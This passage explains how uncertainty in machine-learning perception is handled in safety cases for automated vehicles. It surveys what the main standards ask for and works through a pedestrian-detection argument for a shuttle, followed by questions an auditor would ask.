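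Paterson and colleagues report that clinical use of a decision-support system for prostate cancer revealed hazardous conditions that the design team had not identified. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. These discoveries led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

### What standards and guidance ask for

The National Academies call it "important to decompose" a classifier's error rate into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. This is advice in a research report, not a condition for approval. The main standards and guidance put the emphasis elsewhere:

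- **ISO 21448 (2022).** ISO summarises it as a general argument framework with guidance on safety measures. The summary does not mention the two kinds, and neither does ISO's scope statement for the second edition now in preparation.
- **ISO/PAS 8800 (2024).** *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) presents this specification for AI in road vehicles as filling a gap left by ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive safety requirements from sources such as the definition of the inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. A split of uncertainty is not on that list.
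- **UL 4600.** The National Academies describe this US standard for autonomous products as requiring evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. Their description does not mention the two kinds.
- **AMLAS.** This six-stage method from the University of York produces a safety case alongside the component. Paterson and colleagues include requirements for performance and robustness, a log of assumptions and monitoring after deployment. They do not require developers to separate the two kinds.
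- **European aviation guidance.** EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, lists the "particular sources of uncertainties" in machine learning as a challenge, without dividing them into kinds at that point. It adds that its concept paper is not yet definitive guidance.

Summaries can omit clauses, so developers who must comply with a standard should check its full text. The aviation rules are also changing. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates the current issue of the concept paper to March 2024 and places the next one in a phase that runs to 2027. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

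The wording of a requirement can matter more than the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In the AMLAS example, a detector must find stop signs within 80 m in 95% of frames. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector could meet the requirement while missing one sign in 20 in every frame in which that sign appears, and the car would drive past it. Applying the 95% to each sign would rule this out. Paterson and colleagues translate the requirement into a single accuracy score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. They note that developers must show the chosen score satisfies the original safety requirements.

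### One risk estimate for both kinds

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, say that distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is "not crucial", because probability theory can combine both in one estimate of risk. Their view has practical weight because their framework supported the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

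In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Estimating each miss rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2) gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, so even the sensor with no misses gets a rate above zero. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same person is

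p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the whole car without looking inside would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure.

The saving depends on independence, which Werling and colleagues assume only for this first analysis. If some shared cause made two sensors miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, the true risk would be ten times the estimate. But 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case.

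A single estimate can also hide how much the engineers know. Here are two detectors with the same estimated miss rate:

| Test result | Estimated miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 998 encounters | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| 99 misses in 99,998 encounters | 0.1% | 0.12% |

If the operator's limit is 0.2% with 95% confidence, only the second detector passes. The first might also pass with more testing. Substantially lowering the second detector's rate would require a better design, but the table does not show whether that means a better camera or more training images.

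The disagreement with the National Academies is therefore smaller than it looks. In the BMW example, a miss is an aleatoric event and the engineers' doubt about the miss rate is epistemic. A gap in a detector's training would appear as ordinary misses. Treating it this way is adequate for deciding whether to release a vehicle, but not for choosing a repair. Werling and colleagues themselves say that distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helps engineers understand and address uncertainty in complex systems when data are limited.

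They are more critical of how the standards handle risk targets. They think ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a target for each component, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already done so.

### An argument for one shuttle hazard

In this illustrative example, the shuttle's engineers have added costume images to the training set and now want to argue that the detector recognises people in unusual clothing.

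| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian in clothing that the detector has not learned. |
| Claim | On this route, in clear daylight and at up to 8 m/s, the detector misses at most 1% of such pedestrians. A miss means no report by the time the person is 20 m ahead. |
| Evidence | Engineers staged 300 crossings, each with a different person and a costume kept out of training. The new detector missed nobody, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.0%. The old detector missed 45 people in the same recordings. |
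| Reasoning | The shuttle needs 14.7 m to stop, so a report at 20 m leaves about 5 m to spare. |
| Assumptions | The staged costumes resemble those that people wear on the route. The crossings are independent. The planner brakes for every reported pedestrian in its path. |
| Kind of uncertainty | Mainly epistemic, because new training images removed the 45 misses. |

The claim alone does not show that the shuttle is safe enough. If 50 people a year cross closely in front of it in unusual clothing, a 1% miss rate allows one missed person every two years. If 45 of those crossings happen on carnival days and the operator suspends the service on those days, the figure falls to one every 20 years. The safety case must compare that figure with the operator's limit. If the limit is stricter, the engineers need data from more crossings or another safeguard.

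### Questions for an auditor

Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, discuss a method that suits an audit. They look for "defeaters", possible reasons why a claim is false, and show that each is unlikely or unimportant. For warnings based on uncertainty, they ask whether the warning is accurate and early enough for the system to reach a safe state.

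| Question | Inadequate answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which error does the claim cover? | "The detector is 99% accurate." | "It misses at most 1% of people in unusual clothing at 20 m, in clear daylight on this route." |
| Why do you call the cause epistemic? | "The ensemble's epistemic estimate was high." | "New images cut the misses from 45 to 0 on costumes kept out of training." |
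| Do the detector's two estimates respond to different causes? | "We used the standard formula." | "They failed the separation tests, so we use only total uncertainty." |
| How many independent cases support the bound? | "We tested 15,000 frames." | "We tested 300 crossings, each with a new person and costume." |
| Why do the test cases represent the route? | "We used a large public dataset." | "We recorded what people wore on the route for a year and staged every type we saw." |
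| Do warnings arrive in time? | "The warning score ranks errors well." | "They came in time for only 12 of the old detector's 45 misses, so the argument gives them no credit." |
| Which safeguards could fail together? | "Five ensemble members give us five layers of protection." | "All five learned from the same images, so we count them as one." |
| Who looked for missing hazards? | "Our HAZOP study was complete." | "A second team wrote its own worksheet without seeing ours and found two hazards we had missed." |
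| What would reopen the claim? | "We review the safety case every year." | "We suspend it after any missed person in unusual clothing, any retraining or any change of camera or route." |

The auditor should also ask how the operator would learn of a miss, since the detector does not report people it fails to find. An adequate answer might be that staff review every hard stop and passenger complaint, along with a random sample of recordings.

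Suppose the review shows that the shuttle missed one of the first ten people in unusual clothing that it met in service. Adding these to the staged crossings gives one miss in 310, which raises the 95% upper bound from 1.0% to 1.5%, so the claim no longer holds. About 160 more crossings without a miss would bring the bound back to 1%, but only if the staged and real crossings are alike. A miss so soon after 300 successes suggests that the staged costumes were too easy to detect.

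The engineers therefore have to find the cause before they stage more crossings. If the costume was a type they had not tested, they can collect images of that type, retrain the detector and test it on new examples. They should not rely on the original 300 crossings alone, because the detector passed them all despite this weakness. If the person was carrying a large mirror that reflected the empty road, testing more costumes would not help. The team would have to add a row to the worksheet and decide what the shuttle should do about reflections.

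Field data can also justify fewer restrictions. Burton and Herd would allow an operator to widen the operating conditions as confidence grows, but only after repeating the safety analysis and re-evaluating the argument. Several years without a miss on ordinary days would not by themselves justify running the shuttle during carnival, when people wear costumes and the streets are more crowded.
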